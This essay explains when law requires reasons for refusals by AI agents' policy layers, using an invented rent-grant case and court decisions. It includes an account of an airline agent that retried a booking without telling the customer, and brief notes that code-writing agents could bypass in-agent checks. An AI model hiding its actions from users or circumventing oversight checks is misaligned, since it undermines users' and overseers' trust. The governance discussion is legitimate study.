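# Giving reasons when an AI agent's policy layer refuses: legal duties, records and appeals

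## What a policy layer decides and why the law asks for reasons

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by using software tools, for example to look up a record, send an email or make a payment. Organisations that run agents often place a policy layer between the agent and its tools. This software checks each proposed action before it runs and returns a verdict to allow it, deny it, or escalate it, which means holding it until a person decides. Most verdicts affect nobody outside the organisation, but some determine whether a tenant gets a grant or a traveller gets a visa. Courts have often required officials who refuse such things to give reasons. The same demand for reasons arises when software refuses, even though no official may have considered the case.

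Policy layers exist because agents are hard to predict. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent as a system in which a language model chooses each step as it works, using a set of tools, the history of its earlier steps and often a longer-term memory. The same agent may take different routes through the same task, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. Instructions in the prompt make a forbidden action less likely but cannot block it. Access control can block it, but usually takes no account of the agent's earlier steps. Checks inside the agent run under the agent's own authority, and an agent able to write code could in principle bypass them. A policy layer sits outside the agent and can evaluate each action in context.

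### One payment, step by step

In an invented case, a city housing office uses an agent to process emergency rent grants. One rule in the agent's policy layer forbids payment if the applicant's assets exceed a limit. Another sends any payment above $1,000 to an officer. A classifier (a trained model) gives each application a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the layer blocks payment if the score exceeds 0.80. An applicant asks for $900 towards overdue rent. The applicant's assets are below the limit and the sum is too small to need an officer, but the fraud score is 0.83, so the layer blocks the payment.

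The agent reads the file and proposes the payment by making a tool call, which names a tool (here, one that sends money) and supplies the details. An enforcement point, the software that can hold the call back, intercepts it before it reaches the bank and requests a verdict from a decision point. Older access-control systems put the enforcement point between a user and a resource such as a database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it on the action instead, so that the policy layer can stop a payment even when the agent is fully authorized to read the housing files.

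The call alone contains too little information to judge, so the decision point collects context, such as the applicant's recorded assets, the fraud score, the authority under which the agent acts, and perhaps where the instruction came from. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes these facts from the organisation's own database and a journal of earlier events, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by asserting that a customer has agreed.

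The decision point then evaluates the policy, and the verdict for this applicant is a denial. In Oathpost, the governance product that Shaw tested in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), the decision point writes the verdict to an audit log before returning it to the enforcement point, which acts on it. If the decision point cannot write the log entry, it returns no decision, and a client set to "fail closed" refuses the call. If this fault blocked a payment, the applicant would not receive the money even though no rule or score counted against the claim.

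A verdict also holds only for the facts it was based on. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe an insurance agent that approves a $4,800 claim under a rule that lets it pay less than $5,000 without senior review. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, and the control layer invalidates the earlier approval and escalates the payment. Anyone who later asks why the claim was held up needs the figure the layer used, which may differ from the one now in the file.

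### Rules, classifiers and mixtures of the two

The asset limit is the easy case. A rule engine compares the recorded assets with the limit and returns the same verdict for the same inputs. If it denies the payment, the asset rule is the determining rule, meaning the one that produced the verdict. Cedar, the policy language that Amazon's AgentCore service uses to check agents' tool calls, works this way.

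A rule engine can deny an action that no rule prohibits. LEANGUARD allows an action only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the evaluation runs without error. An action that no rule permits is therefore denied by default. The engine in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) returns the same default denial after a timeout or an internal exception. Two applicants could receive identical refusals, one because the scheme does not cover their kind of claim and the other because the evaluation timed out.

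When a policy layer uses a classifier, as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does in its auto mode, the decision depends on a label or score, not just a written rule. An official can point to the line in a policy that sets an asset limit, but no comparable line in a fraud model explains a score of 0.83.

The housing office's fraud check combines the two, since a written threshold determines what happens to the model's score. Bhadane and colleagues favour this kind of separation. Models, parsers and people produce the signals in their design, the log stores them as values, and fixed rules turn the values into a verdict without any further call to a model. This makes the verdict reproducible, so anyone given a score of 0.83 and a threshold of 0.80 can confirm that a denial followed. The threshold cannot show whether 0.83 was a sensible score for this applicant. Bhadane and colleagues accept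 this limit, and their layer escalates questions of substantive correctness because it cannot settle them.

The format of a message may not reveal which mechanism produced it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) implements one policy layer using heuristics, a language model and logic rules, and all three versions return a decision plus "explanation tags". The shared format makes the versions easy to compare. But a tag from the logic rules can identify the condition that produced the verdict, while a tag from the language model may just be more generated text.

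### Three readers of the same refusal

A refusal can have three audiences with different needs. The agent may retry. The operator (the public body or company that deploys the agent and is responsible for its decisions) or a staff member who uses the agent may change the settings. The affected person, whose claim or account the verdict concerns, may want to appeal and may never have dealt with the agent.

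In two studies with small samples, agents generally completed more tasks when denial messages gave them more detail. When Sankar and colleagues returned the violated rule and a hint instead of a bare denial, the number of actions that agents recovered rose from 34 to 48, and four of five models completed more tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) reran 70 attack cases with different kinds of message. After a denial with full feedback, agents still finished the user's task half the time, compared with 32.5% after a generic notice that the call was denied. The extra detail did not help the attackers, who succeeded in none of the cases under either message.

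Feedback from a policy layer can be useful to software but of no use to a tenant. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes a sample message that reads "Action would exfiltrate sensitive data influenced by untrusted input", followed by advice against emailing external addresses. An agent can act on that message, but a person waiting for the email would learn nothing from it about their own case.

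An operator needs enough detail to see whether the policy itself is at fault. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into automatic checks, produced a draft rule that blocked a retail agent's lookup tools until the customer had authenticated, although the agent needed those tools to authenticate anyone. The system's repair log records the clause and the contradiction, which would be useful to a developer but not to a customer.

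*NOMOS* also describes a case in which neither the message to the customer nor the summary for staff explained how to fix the problem. A customer confirmed an airline booking, but the booking call failed on a formatting error and the agent retried it without telling the customer. The policy gate blocked the retry because the policy required a confirmation immediately before each write, and the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent told the customer that the request "was blocked by our automated policy gate" and transferred the conversation to a member of staff, with a summary that gave the rule's code, AIR-AUTO-PRE-10. The customer could probably have fixed the problem by confirming again.

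For the rent grant, the agent needs a signal that a retry is pointless. The operator needs the score, the threshold and the model version. The applicant needs to know what in the application looked like fraud, which they can't learn from "fraud score 0.83".

### What reasons are for

English and Canadian judges have given fairly similar accounts of why reasons matter. In 2017 the English Court of Appeal heard a challenge to a council's approval of a football stadium on protected Green Belt land, which the council had given against its planning officer's advice and without reasons. Lord Justice Elias said that reasons focus the decision maker's mind, promote public confidence, help people consider whether the decision was lawful, and respect the individual's interest in understanding it (passage reproduced in Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council*, 2017).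 Two years later the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada, in *Vavilov*, described reasons as a shield against arbitrariness and borrowed the phrase "discipline of reasons" for how drafting them makes officials examine their own thinking.

Discipline is the purpose of giving reasons that fits a policy layer worst. A caseworker who has to write down why a tenant is a suspected fraudster may notice while writing that the evidence is thin. This doesn't happen when software fills in a template after the verdict. Giving reasons could discipline only the people who wrote the asset rule and picked 0.80, and only if they have to defend those choices to somebody.

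Respect for the person transfers better, and it applies even when the refusal is correct. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on procedural justice research to argue that people accept adverse decisions more readily when they receive an intelligible explanation, and that even accurate outcomes look arbitrary without one. On this view, the office owes an explanation even to an applicant who did forge a document. But a soothing, false letter might win acceptance just as well, so acceptance alone cannot be the test of a good reason.

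Appeal and review test a decision harder, because someone else checks it. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes the duty to state reasons as enabling citizens to understand a decision so that they can contest it. In *Dover v CPRE Kent* (2017), Lord Carnwath in the UK Supreme Court favoured effective supervision by the courts as the general rationale for the duty. Administrative Law Matters' *The Duty to Give Reasons* points out that nearly every administrative decision is open to review, so this rationale alone would require reasons for nearly all of them. But administrative law has no general duty to give reasons, as Cobbe, Lee and Singh note in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021).

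In his article "Giving Reasons" (1995), quoted in *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer observed that people who give a reason typically provide a "rule, principle, standard, norm, or maxim broader than the decision itself". As he illustrates in his later book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they will carry one whenever rain is forecast. Giving a reason therefore presumptively commits a person to deciding later cases the same way, much as a promise would.

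Under this idea, the housing office's two grounds of refusal bind it to very different degrees. "Your assets exceed the limit" commits the office to refusing the next applicant with the same assets, and anyone who learns that it paid such an applicant can show that it broke that commitment. "Your score exceeded 0.80" is also a general rule, but it commits the office to almost nothing that an outsider could test, since nobody outside knows which facts produce 0.83. If the office retrains the model, the same facts may score 0.76 next month, and the office would then treat two identical tenants differently while still following its stated rule.

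Schauer also took the drawbacks of giving reasons seriously. Someone who gives a reason gives up some freedom in cases they have not yet seen, which is why courts sometimes keep their reasons narrow. Trials would also stall if judges had to explain every "overruled". The loss of flexibility is a weak objection to requiring reasons from a rule engine, which already treats like inputs alike, but the volume of decisions is a stronger one. In Shaw's tests on a single laptop, the decision point sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer, and nobody would want a letter for each. The case for a letter is strongest when a verdict decides something about a person.

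### Reasons, explanation and log

Reasons, explanations and audit logs can each exist without the others. Reasons are the decision maker's actual grounds for the decision, stated to the person entitled to them. An explanation describes how a system arrived at its output, and it is faithful only if it matches what produced that output. The audit log records what the agent requested, which policy applied and the verdict.

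Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, finds a gap in both law and computer science between explaining how a decision came about and giving reasons that justify it. Suppose the applicant's score rose to 0.83 because two other applications gave the same bank account. That explanation is useful, but it is not yet a reason to refuse. A reason would have to connect the shared account to the terms of the scheme, for instance that the office believes one household has claimed twice, which the scheme bars. The applicant could answer that reason, for example by pointing out that housemates share bank accounts.

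An accurate log may still contain no reason. Brandes observes that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often record which rule someone applied, to which material and with what limits. The audit record in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* captures the matched rule and a fingerprint of the policy version, but it stores only the names of attributes, not their values. For a refusal under the asset rule, such an entry would omit the applicant's recorded assets, which the applicant might dispute. A recorded denial also does not prove that the call was blocked. Oathpost, for example, has an observation mode that records a denial but lets the call run.

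Timing also matters, because post hoc reasons, which are written after the decision, may not be the ones behind it. A later account may be accurate, as Brandes concedes, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. Suppose the applicant complains, and a caseworker finds an unsigned tenancy agreement in the file and replies that the office refused the grant because the signature was missing. The agreement is indeed unsigned, and the scheme may well require a signature, but the policy layer blocked the payment because 0.83 is greater than 0.80.

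## Deciding whether reasons are owed, and to whom

Most blocked tool calls create no duty to give anyone reasons. Blocking an agent's attempt to open the wrong folder or send a malformed query doesn't harm any interest that the law protects. An operator can find the exceptions by asking four questions in order. Does the verdict affect a person's rights or interests? Is the operator a public body? If it is a private company, does a statute cover decisions of this kind? Is the verdict itself the decision, or a step towards one? The question about rights and interests comes first because it rules out most blocked calls before anyone needs legal advice.

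### Does the verdict affect a person?

An operator has to follow a blocked call through to the outcome of the case before concluding that it affected nobody. Suppose the housing agent tries to email a tenant's file to an outside address, and the layer blocks the call. The agent uses the office's own portal instead, the claim goes ahead, and the tenant loses nothing. But if the layer blocks a lookup in the tenancy register, the agent may reject the claim because it cannot confirm the tenancy. The tenant then loses a grant because of the block, although the log shows only a failed database read.

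Some refusals affect people too slightly for reasons to be owed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a usable threshold, since its rule on automated decisions covers only legal effects and "similarly" significant ones. A payment that arrives ten minutes late would rarely qualify. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the refusal of a social benefit and the cancellation of a contract as legal effects. For similarly significant effects, the regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The UK regulator adds insurance decisions and access to public services, according to the law firm Cripps.

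Reasons are owed to the person whose interest is directly at stake, who in the case of the rent grant is the tenant. The landlord loses money too, but American constitutional law gives little protection to people whom a decision hurts indirectly. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though they might have to move. The GDPR protects only living individuals, so a company that a bank's software rejects cannot rely on it.

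### Is the operator a public body?

The US Constitution forbids the government to deprive a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had cut off residents' welfare payments and offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court required the hearing to come first, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting. The city had to give recipients notice of a proposed cut and the reasons for it, and the official who decided had to state the reasons and evidence behind the decision, though not in a full legal opinion.

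The residents in *Goldberg* were already receiving benefits, whereas the tenant is only applying for one. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a benefit counts as property only if the person has a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. The Supreme Court has left open whether applicants can have such a claim, though several federal appeals courts have held that they can if the law obliges officials to pay everyone who qualifies. The tenant therefore probably has a protected interest if the grant scheme says the office "shall" pay eligible tenants, but probably not if it says the office "may" pay them.

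Once a protected interest exists, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) governs how much procedure the person gets. A court weighs the private interest, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. The Court allowed the government to end George Eldridge's disability benefits without a prior hearing. But the agency had already sent him its tentative conclusion with reasons and invited him to submit more evidence, and the Court counted such steps among the safeguards against mistakes.

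For the rent grant, the first factor favours the tenant. The grant is only $900, but without it the tenant may lose their home. It also depends on need, like the welfare payments in *Goldberg* and unlike Eldridge's disability benefits.

Even a low error rate can mean that most refusals are wrong. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and that the score exceeds 0.80 for 160 of those and for 3% of the honest ones. The layer then blocks 294 honest applications along with the 160 fraudulent ones, so nearly two-thirds of the refused tenants did nothing wrong. Giving reasons would help many of them, because a tenant who learns that the problem is a shared bank account can explain it.

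Neither the work of giving reasons nor the risk of helping fraudsters seems enough to justify silence. The office would have to write 454 letters, a small burden beside 10,000 applications. It has a fair interest in not teaching fraudsters which facts raise the score, but it can name the shared account without publishing the model. Under *Mathews*, the tenant has a good argument for being given a reason and a chance to answer it, though the office would probably not have to hold a full hearing before every refusal.

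Federal agencies also have a statutory duty to give reasons, which does not depend on any property interest. Section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires prompt notice when an agency denies a person's written application, with "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". It exempts denials that affirm an earlier denial or are self-explanatory. "Fraud score 0.83" would hardly count as self-explanatory. The duty attaches to the person's application, so the agency owes one statement even if its AI agent is blocked ten times while processing the claim. A city housing office falls outside the Act, though state law may impose a similar duty.

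English law, by contrast, imposes no general duty to give reasons. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice, lists the exceptions. A statute may impose the duty, courts usually imply it for decisions of a judicial kind, and fairness may require it in the circumstances. In the leading case, *Doody* (1993), the Home Secretary had not told life prisoners why he set the minimum terms they had to serve. The House of Lords held that he had to show "how his mind is working".

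Courts reached opposite results in two other cases that Sales cites. In *Cunningham* (1991), a prison officer had won an unfair dismissal claim before a civil service board, which awarded him, without explanation, less than half of what an industrial tribunal would have given. The Court of Appeal required the board to give reasons. In the *Institute of Dental Surgery* case (1994), a college wanted to know why a funding council had given its research a low rating. The court refused to require reasons, largely because the rating was a matter of academic judgment.

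Statute often settles whether an English council must give reasons. The Housing Act 1996, for example, requires them when a council decides a homelessness application against the applicant. For a discretionary grant with no such provision, the tenant would have to argue that fairness requires reasons. A refusal that implies fraud looks much closer to *Doody* than to a research rating, since it concerns one person's conduct and that person may be able to rebut the implication.

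Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman with four Canadian-born children, asked to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds and received a refusal letter without reasons. In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness requires a written explanation in some circumstances, such as when the decision matters greatly to the person or when a statute gives a right of appeal. It accepted a junior officer's notes as the reasons because they set out his thinking about Baker's case. An audit log that records only a score and a threshold may not qualify, because it doesn't contain that kind of explanation.

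Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". It binds the EU's own institutions and agencies. National authorities owe a comparable duty when they apply EU law, but it comes from a general principle of EU law, not from Article 41. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* examines how the EU duty works when officials rely on AI. It concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear, and that neither EU data protection law nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps.

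### Does a statute cover private decisions of this kind?

These public law rules don't require a private company to give reasons. It must give them only if a contract or statute says so, and legislatures have mostly imposed the duty for particular kinds of decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to specific reasons. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain why they have suspended a user's account for illegal content or a breach of their terms. Probably no such statute applies when a shop's policy layer refuses a discretionary discount.

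Data protection law applies more widely because it covers both public and private operators. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Rijo explains that the EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

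Article 22 of the GDPR contains no express right to reasons. The nearest equivalent is a duty elsewhere in the regulation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about people. According to the authority's statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they flagged possible fraud or customer ratings that were too low, and drivers lost their income through Uber in the meantime. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement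 by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, treats these as automated decisions because no human took part and a driver with a blocked account cannot earn.

The authority also found that Uber had failed to inform drivers adequately about the automated decisions. According to PPC Land's (2026) reading of the decision, a message that an account is inactive does not meet that duty. The same article dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). In an earlier case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had found such reviews to be merely symbolic, according to Eurofound.

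Better letters would have addressed only the second finding. Where Article 22 prohibits an automated refusal, a good explanation does not make it lawful. The operator has to involve a person or rely on an exception.

Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR have generally allowed significant automated decisions, which were previously prohibited, subject to safeguards. They keep tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) sets out the safeguards in Article 22C: the person must be able to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. None of these applies if a human was meaningfully involved, even if the AI system strongly influenced the result. A tenant whose claim an official refused on the strength of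 a 0.83 score would therefore have to rely on *Doody* or a housing statute.

The EU may loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would turn the article into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land notes that the text would let a company automate a decision even where a human could have made it. An early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop the restructuring, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In mid-November, Turki (2026) still described the GDPR changes as proposals in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder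 to Uncover*, so Article 22 still applied unamended.

### Is the verdict the decision, or a step towards one?

An operator may owe reasons even if its automated output only feeds into a decision that someone else takes, as the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21) shows. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA replied in general terms and pointed out that the lender had made the decision. The lender did not know how the score worked. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, since otherwise the applicant could get an explanation from neither of them.

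A policy layer's denial would easily pass that test, because the enforcement point must follow the verdict, which goes further than drawing strongly on it. But there is hardly any need to rely on *SCHUFA* when the housing office itself runs the fraud model, the threshold and the payment system. The office has then refused a grant by automated means, and Article 22 applies directly.

*SCHUFA* matters more when an outside vendor supplies the fraud score. The vendor could then be making its own automated decision and have its own duty to explain the 0.83. It is uncertain whether the ruling extends to public grants, because it concerned a company deciding whether to enter a contract, and a public grant is not a contract. The extension seems likely, though, because the Court's worry about a gap in protection applies equally to a tenant. The ruling could also cover an escalation if officers receive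 the score and follow it in nearly every case.

The same reasoning applies to refusals made without a classifier. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so a refusal under the written asset limit can also fall within it. The Dutch data protection authority has advised that the word "decision" does little to restrict the article's scope (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024).

Australian law takes the opposite approach. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an official entered some details into a template system, which generated a letter stating that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would clear a taxpayer's debt, including interest. Pintarich paid, and the tax office later pursued him for the interest. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that there had been no decision to waive the interest. The majority reasoned that a decision requires someone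 to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it, and the official had never considered waiving the interest.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal concept of a decision had to change as agencies handed complex decisions to machines, and that the letter was a decision because it looked and functioned like one.

If the majority's test applied to the rent grant, the tenant might have no "decision" to challenge, and so no right to request reasons under the Australian statute that provides for them. Without a decision, though, the claim would still be pending, and the tenant could ask a court to make the office decide it. Australian legislation avoids the problem in some fields, including social security, by expressly authorising computer programs to make decisions.

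Kerr's approach suits policy layers better. Under the majority's approach, an agency could weaken a person's rights by removing the last human from the process, which is when the person most needs those rights. English courts have not settled the point. Sales expects that they will have to decide whether an automated output is a decision in the relevant legal sense, and he advises public bodies to ask first whether they have the power to make decisions this way.

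The table applies the four questions to blocked calls at the housing office, assuming that the scheme entitles eligible tenants to payment.

| Blocked call | Effect on the tenant | Duty to give reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing the file to an outside address, when the office's portal is available | None | No |
| Sending a payment that the bank has already made | None | No |
| Paying while the audit log is down, if a retry succeeds ten minutes later | Trivial delay | No |
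| Looking up the tenancy, after which the agent rejects the claim | Loses the grant | Yes, for the rejection |
| Paying a tenant whose assets exceed the limit | Loses the grant | Yes |
| Paying a tenant whose fraud score is 0.83 | Loses the grant | Yes |

### When an escalation becomes a refusal

While an escalated payment waits for an officer, the office can truthfully tell the tenant that it has not decided yet. But a delay can have the same effect as a refusal. If the tenant's eviction hearing is on the 14th and the payment is still in the queue on the 15th, the tenant has lost what the grant was for, even if the log lists the payment as pending.

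Several legal systems provide remedies for delayed decisions. If an English council misses the deadline for deciding a planning application, usually eight weeks, the developer can appeal as though the council had refused. American courts can compel federal agencies to take action that they have "unreasonably delayed". The Uber decision supports a similar approach for private operators, since the Dutch authority treated even temporary deactivations over suspected fraud as automated decisions because drivers could not work in the meantime.

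An operator can build this into the policy layer by giving each escalation an expiry date based on when the person would suffer the loss, not on the length of the queue. Deciding what to say when the date passes is harder. Some layers turn an unanswered escalation into a denial, but the true reason for that denial is that no officer looked at the claim, and no grant scheme lists that as a ground for refusal. The office would do better to have someone decide before the date and, in the meantime, to tell the tenant what information it needs, such as who else uses the bank account.

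### When an allow verdict needs reasons

The policy layer's verdict applies to the agent's call, and the layer can allow a call that denies a person something. Suppose an agent proposes to close a tenant's grant claim because a document is missing, and a rule permits agents to close incomplete claims. The layer allows the call and the tenant loses the grant. An operator searching the log for "deny" would miss this refusal.

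The permit also can't serve as the reason, because it shows that the agent had authority to close the claim, not which document was missing or why it mattered. The tenant needs to know both. The office has to record what led the agent to propose closing the claim before the policy layer decides.

Other allow verdicts benefit one person at another's expense. In the English planning cases on the football stadium and *Dover*, a local resident and a conservation charity wanted reasons for permissions granted to someone else. In *Dover*, Lord Carnwath suggested that fairness may require a council to give reasons when it grants permission despite substantial public opposition and its own officers' advice, for a project that departs from important policies. Most payments to one tenant fall far short of that standard.

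The case for owing someone reasons is much stronger when a decision causes a direct loss to an identifiable person. Suppose a landlord asks the office to take rent arrears out of a tenant's benefit, and the layer allows the agent to set up the deduction. The tenant did not make the request but now has less to live on. The office owes the tenant an explanation of what it deducted and what evidence of arrears it relied on, and it can give one without disclosing the landlord's bank details.

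## What adequate reasons must contain

An operator can give a tenant a reason for a refusal that explains nothing, such as "You are not entitled to the grant." Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, compared how different legal systems would treat an online platform that rejects a claim with a message like that. Nearly all would hold the refusal unlawful, but the legal systems differ on how much more the operator must write. Courts have developed general tests for public bodies, and legislatures have added more detailed rules for lenders, health insurers and online platforms.

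### Enough to understand the decision

The leading English test for adequate reasons comes from *South Bucks v Porter (No 2)* (2004), a dispute over a caravan site. Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Gypsy woman in serious ill health, had lived for years on Green Belt land she owned, without permission to live there. A planning inspector let her stay because he found that her hardship amounted to "very special circumstances". The Court of Appeal overturned the permission because it wanted a much fuller analysis, but the House of Lords restored it. Others might have decided differently, but the inspector's letter made his reasons clear.

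Under *Porter*, reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must show why the decision maker reached the result and what conclusions the decision maker reached on the "principal important controversial issues", including how any dispute of law or fact was resolved. They can be brief and can pass over minor arguments. A challenge succeeds only if the gap in the reasons has substantially prejudiced the person bringing it, for example by leaving a real doubt about whether the decision was lawful. *Reasons* (Goudie, 2025) reports that the High Court applied the same test that year in a case about a waste incinerator.

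The Lords also expected reasons to help a disappointed developer judge whether a different application might succeed. A refused tenant needs the same help, but can't tell from the figure 0.83 that applying again with a different bank account might work.

In *Porter*, the Lords allowed short reasons because planning letters go to people who already know the issues and the arguments, often after a public inquiry. That justification applies poorly to a tenant refused by a policy layer, who has not argued the case with anyone and may not know that anyone suspected fraud. The housing office therefore has to supply background that a planning inspector can leave out.

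### Answering the person

In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a justifiable outcome is not enough. The registrar of citizenship had cancelled the citizenship certificate of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. The court held the cancellation unreasonable and asked for justification, transparency and intelligibility. Where the law requires reasons, the decision maker must justify the decision "by way of those reasons", as quoted in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*. By that standard, an office that sent the tenant only a score hasn't justified the refusal, even if the tenant really has claimed twice.

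*Vavilov* also requires reasons to lead coherently from premises to conclusion, without circular reasoning. Later courts have rejected boilerplate that does not respond to the evidence or arguments, according to Administrative Law Matters' *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov*. "We refused your claim because it failed our fraud check" is nearly circular, since the tenant is asking why it failed.

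The hardest requirement for a policy layer to meet is that decision makers must "meaningfully grapple" with the person's central arguments, as Administrative Law Matters' *Responsive Reasons in Administrative Law* quotes the judgment. Suppose the tenant attached a note explaining that three housemates share one account. If the fraud model uses only the form's fields, no one has considered the note, and no template can truthfully answer it. The office has to have someone read the note before refusing.

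The Supreme Court of Canada has since enforced these requirements against the country's immigration appeal tribunal. According to WeirFoulds' *Reasons Where It Begins and Ends*, the tribunal's reasons in *Mason* (2023) left doubt about whether it had noticed two key arguments, and they did not reflect that the people concerned might be deported. In *Pepa* (2025), the tribunal had decided that a woman could not appeal against her removal because her visa had expired before officials issued the removal order. A 7–2 majority set that decision aside for lack of justification, according to Torys' *Supreme Court confirms that justification is key in administrative decision making* (2025).

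English and Canadian law differ on whether the stakes affect how much the reasons must contain. *Vavilov* requires more of the reasons when the consequences are harsh, whereas the House of Lords held in *Porter* that the standard does not rise with the importance of the case. The difference probably matters little for the fraud refusal, because under *Porter* the detail required depends on the issues, and an implied accusation of fraud raises an obvious issue of fact. It would matter more for a simple refusal with severe results. If a tenant's assets exceeded the limit by $40 and eviction followed, an English court might accept one sentence of reasons, while a Canadian court would want to see that the office had considered the eviction, at least if the scheme allowed exceptions.

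### Connecting the facts to the choice

American courts ask whether an agency has explained how its facts led to its decision. In the early 1980s, the federal road safety agency dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. It doubted that the belts would save many lives, since carmakers planned to fit a type that passengers could detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court rejected this explanation. The agency had ignored the difference between a detachable automatic belt and an ordinary manual one, and it hadn't explained why it could not require belts that do not detach. The Court said an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", a phrase that *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) also quotes.

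*State Farm* concerned a regulation, but courts apply the same test to individual refusals. The Federal Aviation Administration refused medical clearance to a pilot named Solondz, who took the antidepressant mirtazapine. The agency considers pilots on some other antidepressants, such as Lexapro, case by case, but it bars everyone who takes mirtazapine. In 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted that the agency has wide discretion over which drugs are safe for pilots, but ruled against it because it had not explained why it treated mirtazapine differently.

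An operator that writes its own rule may therefore have to justify the rule as well as cite it. If the legislature set the housing scheme's asset limit, the office can apply it without justifying it. But the office chose the 0.80 threshold, so a tenant could fairly ask what a score above 0.80 proves. On the earlier figures, most of the applicants this threshold blocks are honest. A high score is therefore a poor reason to refuse a claim outright, though it is a good reason to have an officer look at it.

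### Reasons that arrive after the decision

Courts restrict the reasons a public body can add once someone challenges its decision. The American rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a dispute over the reorganisation of a water company. The company's managers had bought preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans, and the SEC refused to let them convert it on the same terms as other holders. The SEC relied on principles it believed judges had established. The US Supreme Court found that judges had established no such principles, and it would not uphold the order on any ground the SEC had not used.

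The SEC then reconsidered and reached the same result, relying on the statute and its own experience of reorganisations. In 1947 the US Supreme Court upheld the new order. The *Chenery* rule therefore lets an agency reach the same outcome for a better reason, but only if it decides the case again.

*DHS v. Regents* (2020) shows how strictly courts can apply this rule. In 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting homeland security secretary, ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. She said the programme was unlawful. After a court found this explanation too thin, the next secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, kept Duke's decision and gave three reasons: DACA was illegal, it was at least legally doubtful, and it was bad policy. The US Supreme Court disregarded the legal doubts and the policy arguments because Duke had not relied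 on them. An agency can elaborate on its original reason or make a new decision for new reasons, but it can't add new reasons to the old decision.

Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule should restrain only lawyers in court, not the agency's own officials. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". New reasons from either source force the person challenging the decision to respond to a changing justification.

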